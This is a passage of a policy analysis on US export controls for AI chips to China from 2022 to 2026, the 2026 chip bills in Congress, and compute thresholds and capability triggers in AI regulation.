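The 2023 rule also extended licence requirements to many more countries and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had received 43 comments on the 2022 rule. One member of Congress passed on a warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would replace American products. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it shared the concern about the US acting alone. It pointed to narrower wording elsewhere in the rule but did not estimate how much China could produce.

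Other commenters wanted more time to prepare. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts, but it gave companies 30 days before most of the new rule took effect. Within a week, the government told Nvidia that the new requirements applied to its main AI chips immediately.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

By 2025 the main worry was that Chinese companies would get chips through third countries. A week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions for about 18 close allies. Most other countries could each receive up to 790 million TPP of chips from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and companies that met security standards could get more. The rule also covered the weights of the most heavily trained closed AI models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's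 *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted safeguards.

Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule. On 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Chip companies and allied governments had objected strongly. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia agreed to a large chip sale in Saudi Arabia, where President Trump was visiting. Sales and diplomacy explain the withdrawal better than any new evidence about AI, although the change of president alone might have been enough to cause it.

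BIS did not formally repeal the rule for another 18 months, which unexpectedly created uncertainty about the 2023 requirement for companies headquartered in China. The diffusion rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations, and BIS had to clarify whether it still applied (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), the question was whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia had been able to buy high-end chips. Guidance issued on 31 May confirmed that the requirement had applied throughout (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). But data centres that might have received chips without a valid licence did not have to stop using them.

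### The H20 ban and its reversal

The second Trump administration began by tightening controls on China. In March 2025 it added more Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing organisations to the Entity List (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). In April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speed. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

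AI progress may have contributed to the ban. In January DeepSeek had released a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and the H20 was well suited to running such models. But the government published no assessment making this connection.

In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences after all. The chip had not changed in those three months, and the government reported no new evidence about its military use. Commerce Secretary Lutnick connected the decision to a deal on Chinese rare earth magnets and said the H20 was far from Nvidia's best product. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold very few.

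### Licences for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS began reviewing applications case by case for chips already available to American buyers, provided they had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS appears to have set the limit to include products that Trump had already approved.

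To qualify, an exporter had to meet several conditions:

- The total computing power of a product's shipments to China could not exceed half of what the exporter had shipped to American customers since the product's launch.
- The sales could not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- Military users and companies on the Entity List could not use the chips, even remotely.
- The buyer had to screen its customers, and the exporter had to give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places.
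- An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment.

The first two conditions protected American supply. Neither depended on how capable Chinese AI was or on how many chips China made for itself.

Officials justified the change mainly on commercial grounds. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump's argument that the change would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen American technology. The usual strategic argument was that Chinese developers who kept using Nvidia's chips would have less reason to build on Huawei's. But when BIS posted the rule, White House adviser David Sacks was already saying that China was rejecting the H200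 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the rule would let China buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would make that year. They conclude that the sales would help Chinese companies train better models in the short term but would not keep them using American chips, because Beijing was still promoting domestic ones. Beijing reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips. Its restrictions probably limited shipments more than the American cap did, so the estimate is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

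Tang and Tran also find it unclear whether the United States wants to cap China's abilities, slow their growth or only influence how they develop. In 2000, Congress's auditors asked a similar question about fast computers.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to Chinese companies, which could use the chips without importing them.

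The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted remote access to advanced chips from 19 November. It requires a licence to supply these chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), equal to about 760 H200s, to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted systems that recommend products or posts, which it considers less dangerous.

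BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that work together as one system, but customers could still divide their work among unconnected data centres. Tang and Tran report that if a project can be split across ten clusters, officials may need to set their limit ten times lower, which would subject many ordinary users to closer monitoring.

Officials had known about this workaround for years. A scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, better explains the rule's timing. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In early November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but he returned within two weeks. Treasury Secretary Bessent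 criticised Commerce for restricting Megaspeed too late. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to protect relations with China.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says it was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS did not write. By then Nvidia was already limiting how much capacity its partners could rent to Chinese customers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that black-market prices for a rack of its B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. Such prices suggest that the controls were keeping chips scarce in China, but they also make smuggling more profitable.

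### What drove each change

| Change | Effect | Reason officials gave | Likely main driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Tightened | Weapons, military AI and surveillance | Fear of China's military growth |
| October 2023 rule | Tightened | Making the 2022 controls more effective | Chips designed to fall below the limit |
| January 2025 diffusion rule | Tightened, on paper | Keeping advanced AI from malicious actors | Access through third countries |
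| May 2025 withdrawal | Loosened, on paper | A better rule would replace it | Sales, allies' objections and a new president |
| April 2025 H20 ban | Tightened | Possible use in a Chinese supercomputer | Unclear; perhaps DeepSeek's progress |
| July 2025 H20 release | Loosened | A trade deal, and the chip's modest abilities | Diplomacy and sales |
| January 2026 H200 rule | Loosened | American jobs and technological leadership | Sales and diplomacy |
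| November 2026 rule | Tightened | Chinese use of data centres abroad | A known workaround, made urgent by a scandal |

AI progress does not clearly explain any single change, though it made all of them more consequential. Chinese chip output mattered mainly as an argument for selling more chips to China. Officials responded more consistently to workarounds than to either, perhaps because it is much easier to identify a chip redesigned to fall just below a limit than a change in when very capable AI will probably arrive.

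### Whether the limits only tightened

The speed of the chips that China could buy fell and then recovered, which contradicts the ratchet claim. Until late 2023 Chinese companies could buy the H800, which has a TPP of about 15,800. The fastest chip they could buy after that was the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, and in April 2025 they lost access to it as well. Since January 2026 they have been able to buy the H200 under licence. It has the same TPP as the H800, with more memory and faster links to other chips.

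The performance limit has still fallen relative to the best American chips. The H800 computed as fast as anything Nvidia sold in early 2023, but the H200 has less than half the TPP of the later B200 (about 36,000).

The legal reach of the controls did ratchet up. In 2022 the chip limits covered sales to China. By the end of 2026 they also covered Chinese-owned companies everywhere, computing power rented abroad, and sales to dozens of other countries. The H200 rule left the licence requirement in place, so BIS would need only one more rule to go back to refusing applications. Even when BIS repealed the diffusion rule, it kept that rule's worldwide reach over chips made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster says the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022.

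This fits the narrower version of Higgs's argument, but it is only a partial test because neither administration thought the contest with China was over. The four years show that officials can loosen a chip limit when they want to, but not yet whether they would give up the power to impose one once they no longer needed it.

### Timelines and conditions for ending the controls

The two dated predictions in the 2022 rule were the forecast about nuclear weapons and China's stated goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Neither was an AI timeline, and China's goal indicates little about what AI will be able to do by then. The 2023 rule warned that advanced models could improve weapons design but gave no date. The November 2026 rule uses "super intelligence" throughout, but only because an executive order had made it the government's term for all AI.

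Some officials did have timelines. Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's White House adviser on AI, said in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable systems would probably arrive during Trump's term. That August, Sacks argued that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. Buchanan's view fit the tighter limits he supported under Biden, and Sacks's fit the increased sales he supported under Trump. But BIS did not write a forecast into its rules, so nobody could later check a rule against one.

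BIS came closest to an exit condition in 2022, when it promised to replace its own chip control if an international export-control group adopted one. That would have changed the legal basis of the control without ending it. BIS put end dates on some permissions. The 2022 rule included a temporary licence for companies that made parts in China for products sold elsewhere, and a similar provision in the 2023 rule ended on 1 January 2026. These permissions lapsed when nobody acted, which made the controls stricter.

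In 2023 a commenter asked BIS to publish the policy reasons for its chip controls. BIS replied that it encouraged its experts and industry advisers to re-examine controls regularly, whatever the original reason for them. It set no date for these reviews and did not require anyone to publish the results.

### Flexibility or instability

Defenders of this record can point to corrections. BIS fixed a badly designed limit within about a year. It dropped the diffusion rule before companies had to reorganise their sales around it, and later restricted a workaround that its own advice had allowed. If the 2022 limits had been set by statute, Nvidia might have kept selling H800s until Congress amended it.

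Critics can point to Chinese internet companies, which in 2023 reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia's chips for China, partly because they feared that Washington would ban them. Reversals also weaken the case for selling to China. If a Chinese company expects a 30% chance each year that the US or Chinese government will stop its purchases, it would put its chance of being able to keep buying for three years at about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The company would have good reason to adapt its software to Huawei's chips even while Nvidia's were available and better.

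The 2023 and November 2026 rules fit the favourable reading best, because in each case officials identified a specific workaround and wrote a rule to close it. The H20 reversal fits the critical reading. Nvidia lost billions of dollars, the government gained leverage in negotiations, and Chinese companies learned that American supply could stop without warning. The H200 rule is harder to judge, because BIS attached detailed conditions to the sales but did not say what result would show that allowing them had been a mistake.

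## The chip export bills of 2026: an 18-month ban, frozen limits and permanent controls

In 2026 Congress moved to write limits on AI chip sales into statute, so that BIS could no longer loosen them by issuing a rule. It considered three bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and a few other countries, and give Congress notice of other AI chip sales to them. The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to check where their chips end up. By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put all three into the annual defence authorisation act, but they had not released the final text. The AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on the most advanced chips had no end date when the bill was introduced, but the ban in the Senate's defence bill lasts 18 months.

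### Covered and restricted chips

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on 30 April. It creates two classes of data-centre chip. A chip is "covered" if BIS already lists it as an advanced AI chip, if it is substantially similar to one that BIS lists, or if it meets any of these tests:

- a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800
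- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2
- memory that moves at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, links to other chips that move at least 1,100, or a combined total of at least 1,700.

The first three tests repeat the limits BIS set in October 2023. The fourth catches slower chips with fast memory, like Nvidia's H20.

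A covered chip is also "restricted" if it meets any of these stricter tests:

- a TPP of at least 21,000
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21
- any of the first three tests for covered chips, if the chip first went on the market after 1 January 2026.

BIS could license covered chips for China but would have to refuse every application for restricted ones. The drafters seem to have set the limits to keep Nvidia's H200 out of the restricted class. Its TPP is about 15,800, and its density is 15,800 / 814, or about 19.4, just below the limit of 21. The newer B200, a Blackwell chip, is fast enough to be restricted. Both classes exclude chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

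### The strategy that starts the clocks

The introduced bill would work in four stages:

1. On the day it became law, all existing licences to sell covered chips to China would end. BIS would have to refuse any new application within one business day.
2. The Commerce Department would send Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", written with other departments and the director of national intelligence. The ban on covered chips would end 14 days later, but the ban on restricted chips would continue.
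3. Before approving a licence for covered chips, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and wait 30 days, or 60 if it sent the papers between 10 July and 7 September. It would also have to certify that the sale would not harm national security, American chip supply or the American lead in computing power, and that safeguards would keep the buyer from helping China's armed forces or intelligence agencies.
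4. From 24 months after the strategy, BIS could change the technical limits for either class. It would need a majority vote of a committee of several departments, and the change could have "no adverse impact" on national security. At least 30 days beforehand, Commerce would have to consult the congressional committees and send them an updated strategy.

The bill sets no deadline for the strategy and no standard for its quality, and Congress does not have to approve it. Commerce could keep the ban on covered chips indefinitely by never finishing the strategy, or end it quickly by submitting a cursory one. If the bill became law in December 2026 and Commerce submitted the strategy on 1 March 2027, the ban would end on 15 March. BIS could approve its first licence in mid-April, and could change the limits from 1 March 2029.

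President Trump will have left office by then, because his term ends on 20 January 2029. Unless Commerce submitted the strategy by 20 January 2027, his administration could never change the limits, whatever it learned about AI or Chinese chips.

The freeze would mostly prevent loosening. BIS could still refuse any licence for a covered chip. It could probably also cover more chips by adding them to its own list of advanced AI chips, which the bill's definition refers to. But it could not remove a chip that met one of the bill's numerical tests. Even after 24 months, loosening would be difficult, because almost any increase in a limit carries some military risk and the bill does not let officials weigh that risk against a benefit.

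### How the frozen limits would treat a chip sold in 2028

The H100, which computes as fast as the H200, went on sale in 2022, and the B200 followed about two years later with 2.3 times the TPP. If the best chips keep improving at that rate, the leading chip of 2028 will have a TPP of about

36,000 × (36,000 / 15,800)² ≈ 187,000.

| Chip | TPP | Class under the introduced bill |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Covered, because of its fast memory |
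| H200 | About 15,800 | Covered |
| B200 | About 36,000 | Restricted |
| A cheap data-centre chip launched in 2028 | 5,000 | Restricted, because it is new |
| The leading chip of 2028 | About 187,000 | Restricted |

Almost any limit that Congress might choose would restrict the leading chip, so the cheap chip shows the effect of the freeze better. It would have less than a third of the H200's TPP, yet BIS would have to refuse it a licence while remaining free to license the H200. Even a smaller version of the H20 could be banned, because its density would reach 3.2 if Nvidia kept the same TPP and shrank the chip from 814 square millimetres to 740 or less.

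The American AI chips China could buy would therefore stay largely limited to those on the market by the start of 2026. A TPP of 4,800 was about 30% of the best chip's in 2022 and would be less than 3% by 2028, so the control would become much stricter. Unlike the frozen computer limits of the 1990s, it would not come to restrict ordinary computers, because the bill covers only data-centre chips.

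The 4,800 limit may already be close to what China can make. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. If this comparison refers to the B200 and to TPP, Huawei's best chips score very roughly 4,500 to 7,200. The limit could then bar Nvidia from selling China a new chip no faster than Huawei's own. Supporters can answer that Chinese factories make too few of these chips, so each imported chip would still add to China's total computing power.

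### The House and Senate versions

Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, offered the bill as an amendment to the House defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the same chip classes, freeze and open-ended ban on restricted chips. It also bars BIS from licensing covered chips if Congress passes a joint resolution against the sale within the 30 days. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns for the bills, compares this kind of review to congressional oversight of foreign arms sales.

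This would be a weak check, because the president could veto the resolution. The amendment also sets no fast-track procedure for a vote, so leaders in either house could let the 30 days run out. Congress could already pass such a law without the amendment. The notice would probably matter more, because the committees would see who was buying, how many chips they wanted and why BIS thought the sale was safe.

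The Senate's defence-bill version is less strict about time. According to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, it extends the existing prohibition on the most advanced chips "for 18 months". Licences for less advanced chips would require certifications about American supply, factory capacity and remote access, much like the conditions in the H200 rule.

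*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report that the senator reposted, describes this as a cut from two years to 18 months, but the introduced bill contains no two-year ban. The report may refer to the 24-month freeze, since officials could not have relaxed the definition of a restricted chip until it ended.

### The bills' status in December 2026

The AI OVERWATCH Act had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 2 in January, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports it. The defence bills that were to carry it had much less support. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its defence bill by only 216 to 212 on 22 July. Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to move towards debating its own version had failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats objected to the Iran war and the bill's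 cost, not to the chip provisions. The White House also opposed the chip bills, according to Semafor.

Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve them. According to Faisal, the measures would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for "at least 18 months" and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other chips. As of 4 December, leaders expected to release the defence package within days, but both houses still had to pass it and the president had to sign it.

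### What happens after 18 months

Banks's summary gives no start date for the 18-month ban and does not cover what happens after it. If the ban starts with a signing in December 2026, it will end in June 2028.

The end of the 18-month ban would probably not open the Chinese market by itself. In the introduced bill, the licence requirement is separate from the ban and has no end date, and BIS already has its own rules against selling such chips to China. When the ban lapsed, the executive would regain the power to decide whether to approve sales, whereas the expiry of Section 702 took a power away from the executive. If the ban lapsed in June 2028, President Trump could decide on sales for his last seven months in office, although supporters want the ban partly because they do not trust presidents to keep the controls.

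The timetable for renewing the ban would be awkward for Congress. The defence act is the obvious bill for a renewal, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. But since fiscal 1977 it has become law about 45 days into the fiscal year on average, in mid-November. Supporters would probably have to renew the ban in the act due in late 2027, after only a year of experience with it. If they waited for the next act, the ban would lapse several months before it passed.

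An 18-month ban is still easier to defend under uncertainty than one with no end date. It would cover much of the period in which the shortest AI timelines place the arrival of very capable AI. If those forecasts proved wrong, the ban would have cost a year and a half of sales to China. Nvidia would lose little, because it no longer counts on those sales. But very capable AI might arrive in 2029, after the ban had lapsed.

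### The MATCH and Chip Security Acts

The MATCH Act (S. 4281 in the Senate and H.R. 8170 in the House) covers machines made by foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. According to Faisal, it would give allied governments 150 days to align their export controls with American ones. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. Faisal mentions no end date for these limits. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Act would cost the company a lot of money, and the Dutch government has no vote in Congress.

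The case for controlling exports of chipmaking machines depends less on a short AI timeline than the case for banning chip exports, because new chip factories take years to add computing power. Someone who expects decisive AI in 2035 could therefore reasonably support the MATCH Act and oppose the AI OVERWATCH Act. Congress has attached both to the defence act, so its members will probably not vote on them separately.

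*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), another House Rules Committee document, contains Representative Bill Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act, which gives Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. This could be an on-site inspection, a company's attestation that it still has its chips, or software that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal. The text rules out remote kill switches. Within two years of the law's passage, and then yearly for three more years, Commerce would review whether to improve the methods. It would then have up to two years to require any improvements.

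Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that some of the bill's deadlines are longer than the author's own AI timelines. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the dates support the objection. If the law passed in December 2026, tracking might not begin until December 2027, and improvements identified at Commerce's first review might not apply until December 2030. Those improvements would be almost useless to someone who expects decisive AI by 2028. These are the latest dates the bill allows, so Commerce could act sooner, but reliable tracking takes time to develop whatever the forecast.

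### The case for putting the limits in statute

Supporters' best argument, drawn from recent bargaining, is that a president who has no legal power to sell China the best chips cannot trade them for something else, so Beijing has less reason to ask. In 2025 the administration loosened its limits on the H20 and suspended its rule on subsidiaries while negotiating with China over trade. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats publicly pressed Trump on export controls when he met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026.

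A statute would also make lobbying harder, because a company would have to persuade Congress and not just a few officials. Nvidia managed that in 2025, when, with White House backing, it got an earlier chip bill by Banks removed from the defence act. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting that bill, and asked why its chief executive, Jensen Huang, now said he was "for it". If Nvidia has stopped resisting, it is perhaps partly because it has little Chinese business left to protect. That would be a form of lock-in, because the controls would have weakened the company with the most reason to seek their repeal.

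Supporters also argue that the controls are working. Feith expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei's best chips to widen to as much as 17 times by 2027, and credits the controls with much of the gap. If Feith is right, a president who loosened the controls would give up a growing advantage. The forecast is also a reason to check the gap in 2027, since a much smaller one would weaken the supporters' case.

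### The case against a fixed statute

The main drawback is that officials could not act on new evidence. Under the bill as introduced, BIS could not change the limits for restricted chips until the freeze ended, even if Chinese factories began making large numbers of comparable chips in 2028. The bill ties its definitions to a fixed date, 1 January 2026, just as the Helms–Burton Act fixed the Cuba embargo as it stood on 1 March 1996.

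Giving up a bargaining tool also has a drawback. In July, Beijing condemned the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). That reaction suggests that China would make concessions to avoid them, perhaps on rare earths. Lawfare describes the dispute over the AI OVERWATCH Act partly as a struggle between Congress and the president over control of export policy.

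The introduced bill would also give American cloud companies a reason to oppose its repeal, because they would lose a valuable exemption. It would let "trusted" American companies install covered chips in most other countries without the usual licence, as long as they kept control of the chips and kept at least half of their total computing power in the United States.

One law could address both sides' main concerns. Congress could stop a president from trading chips for minerals and still let BIS change a limit when it published evidence that the limit had stopped working. The introduced bill's conditions for a later change come fairly close to this, because they require analysis, a vote of several departments and notice to Congress. The 24-month freeze is the hardest part to justify, because it blocks well-supported changes as well as diplomatic favours.

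### Whether any review would test the forecast

The AI OVERWATCH Act treats competition with China as a race that one side will win. Banks has said that the winner "will determine the future of global military superiority". Yet none of the strategy's six required topics covers whether the race has a finish line or when decisive AI is likely to arrive.

| Review | How often | What officials must assess | What follows |
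|---|---|---|---|
| Victory Strategy (AI OVERWATCH Act) | Once, then before any change to the limits | How to win the race, the effects of chip sales, and China's chip output | The 14-day and 24-month clocks start, whatever it finds |
| Military AI report (House amendment) | Yearly | How China's armed forces use AI | Nothing |
| Foreign competition (Chip Security Act) | Yearly | How well foreign AI chips compete with American ones | Commerce may waive the tracking rules |
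| Tracking methods (Chip Security Act) | Within two years, then yearly for three years | Whether better methods exist | Commerce may require them |

Some of the strategy's questions are good. Officials would have to determine whether China would reduce its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips, a central dispute between supporters and opponents of the controls. They would also have to estimate, where feasible, how capable China's AI would be with only Chinese-made chips. But the production estimates cover only fiscal years 2026 and 2027, and officials would update the strategy only if they already wanted to change a limit. The ban on restricted chips would continue even if they found it useless.

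The review of foreign competition comes closest to a working trigger, because it happens every year and can lead to a change. But Commerce could grant a waiver only if it found that tracking unduly burdened American competitiveness, that tracking was inconsistent with national security, and that Commerce's other export powers had not solved the problem of foreign chips. The waiver would lift only the tracking rules and leave the ban on sales in place.

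June 2028 would be a better expiry date for testing the forecast. By then it should be clear whether the predictions of powerful AI in 2026 or 2027 were right, and the date in Feith's prediction about Huawei will have arrived. Congress would need a report on both a few months before the expiry, from someone other than the department that issues the licences.

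## Compute thresholds and capability triggers in AI rules

The main laws on AI models use compute thresholds, which apply a rule to any model whose training took more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. AI companies have relied more on capability triggers, which require stronger safeguards once tests show that a model can do something dangerous. Compute is easy to measure, but a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to danger every year. A capability trigger is tied more directly to danger, but when Anthropic came to apply one of its own in 2025, its tests could not establish whether the model had met it. Nearly all existing triggers tighten rules, so they are little help to an official deciding when to relax a policy because very capable AI has not arrived.

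### Three thresholds and who can change them

Developers can estimate training compute before they start. An Nvidia H200 chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If chips run at 40% of that speed in practice, 2,900 of them would take about 100 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, and 29,000 would take the same time to perform 10²⁶. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with abilities and risks. They recommend it only as a first filter, since it is an imperfect proxy for risk.

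President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the higher figure, 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than that and share the results of its safety tests. The Commerce Department could change the threshold, and in September 2024 it proposed a reporting rule that would have kept the threshold at 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

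The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

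The Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act when technical progress makes this necessary. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular reviews of the threshold in a study for the Commission, part of the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. A threshold review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Commission does not appear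 to have changed the threshold since.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's technology department must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the law's definitions. Only the Legislature can change the threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, links the department's duty to the risk that the law will gradually cover more developers than legislators intended.

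| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it | On what evidence | Changed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ | The Commerce Department | None specified | No, but the president revoked the whole order |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | Technical progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware | Apparently not |
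| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The Legislature, after a yearly recommendation | Technical developments, scientific literature and accepted standards | No; the first report is due by 1 January 2027 |

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given the yearly review more force by requiring a state agency to issue new regulations every year to update the definition of a covered model. Under SB 53, the existing threshold stays in place if legislators ignore the report.

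The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists three things the department must consider in its review: whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. All three favour a compute number over a test of dangerous abilities, so if the department recommends a change, it will probably be to the number rather than to the kind of measure. According to Spencer Fane, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would block state laws on frontier AI safety for three years, so the review may also lose its purpose early.

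### How a fixed threshold ages

Better training methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires. If the requirement halves every m months, a tenfold saving takes

m × log₂(10) ≈ 3.3m months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. That makes m, the time it takes for the compute needed for a given ability to halve, about 7.6 months, close to the eight months that Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). At that rate, a tenfold saving takes about 25 months, so a developer who needed 10²⁶ operations for some ability in October 2023 would have needed only 10²⁵ by November 2025. By December 2026 the developer would need about 3 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

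Progress may now be faster than that. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), the evaluation group METR used OpenAI's data to calculate that the errors OpenAI's models make in predicting text have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. These errors also fall when a company uses more compute, so the finding does not give a new value for m. But if m had dropped to four months, a tenfold saving would take 13 months.

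As chips improve and companies spend more on them, more models cross any fixed compute threshold, and a growing number of them are no longer near the frontier. The threshold also misses small new models that are as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2023.

Legislators who fear a particular ability should lower the compute threshold over time, while those who want to regulate only the leading developers should raise it. SB 53 calls for a definition that applies to models "at the frontier", which points to a higher threshold. The EU text is less clear because the Commission is to consider algorithmic improvements, which favor a lower threshold, and also keep up with the state of the art, which favors a higher one. US officials faced a similar question in the 1990s and never settled whether limits on fast computers should block particular weapons or preserve a lead.

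### If-then commitments

Testing for the dangerous ability itself avoids relying on a compute threshold that becomes outdated. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a certain ability, it will delay release or further development until specific safeguards are in place. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a malicious user through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to reliably prevent determined users from getting such advice and make it very unlikely that terrorists could obtain the model's weights.

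People can agree on such a commitment without agreeing on an AI timeline. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year also expects the safeguards next year, while someone who expects it in 2050 expects to pay for little except testing until then. A ban on chip sales doesn't allow this compromise, because it has costs from the first day whichever forecast is right.

It is hard to test whether a model has reached a capability trigger. Researchers can't run the ideal experiment, which would ask amateurs with a model and basic equipment to build and release a biological or chemical weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. They can substitute harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but most often they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails an easy test is unlikely to be dangerous, but one that passes may still be unable to help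 with the real task. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, with safeguards starting when tests suggest that the model is close to having the ability.

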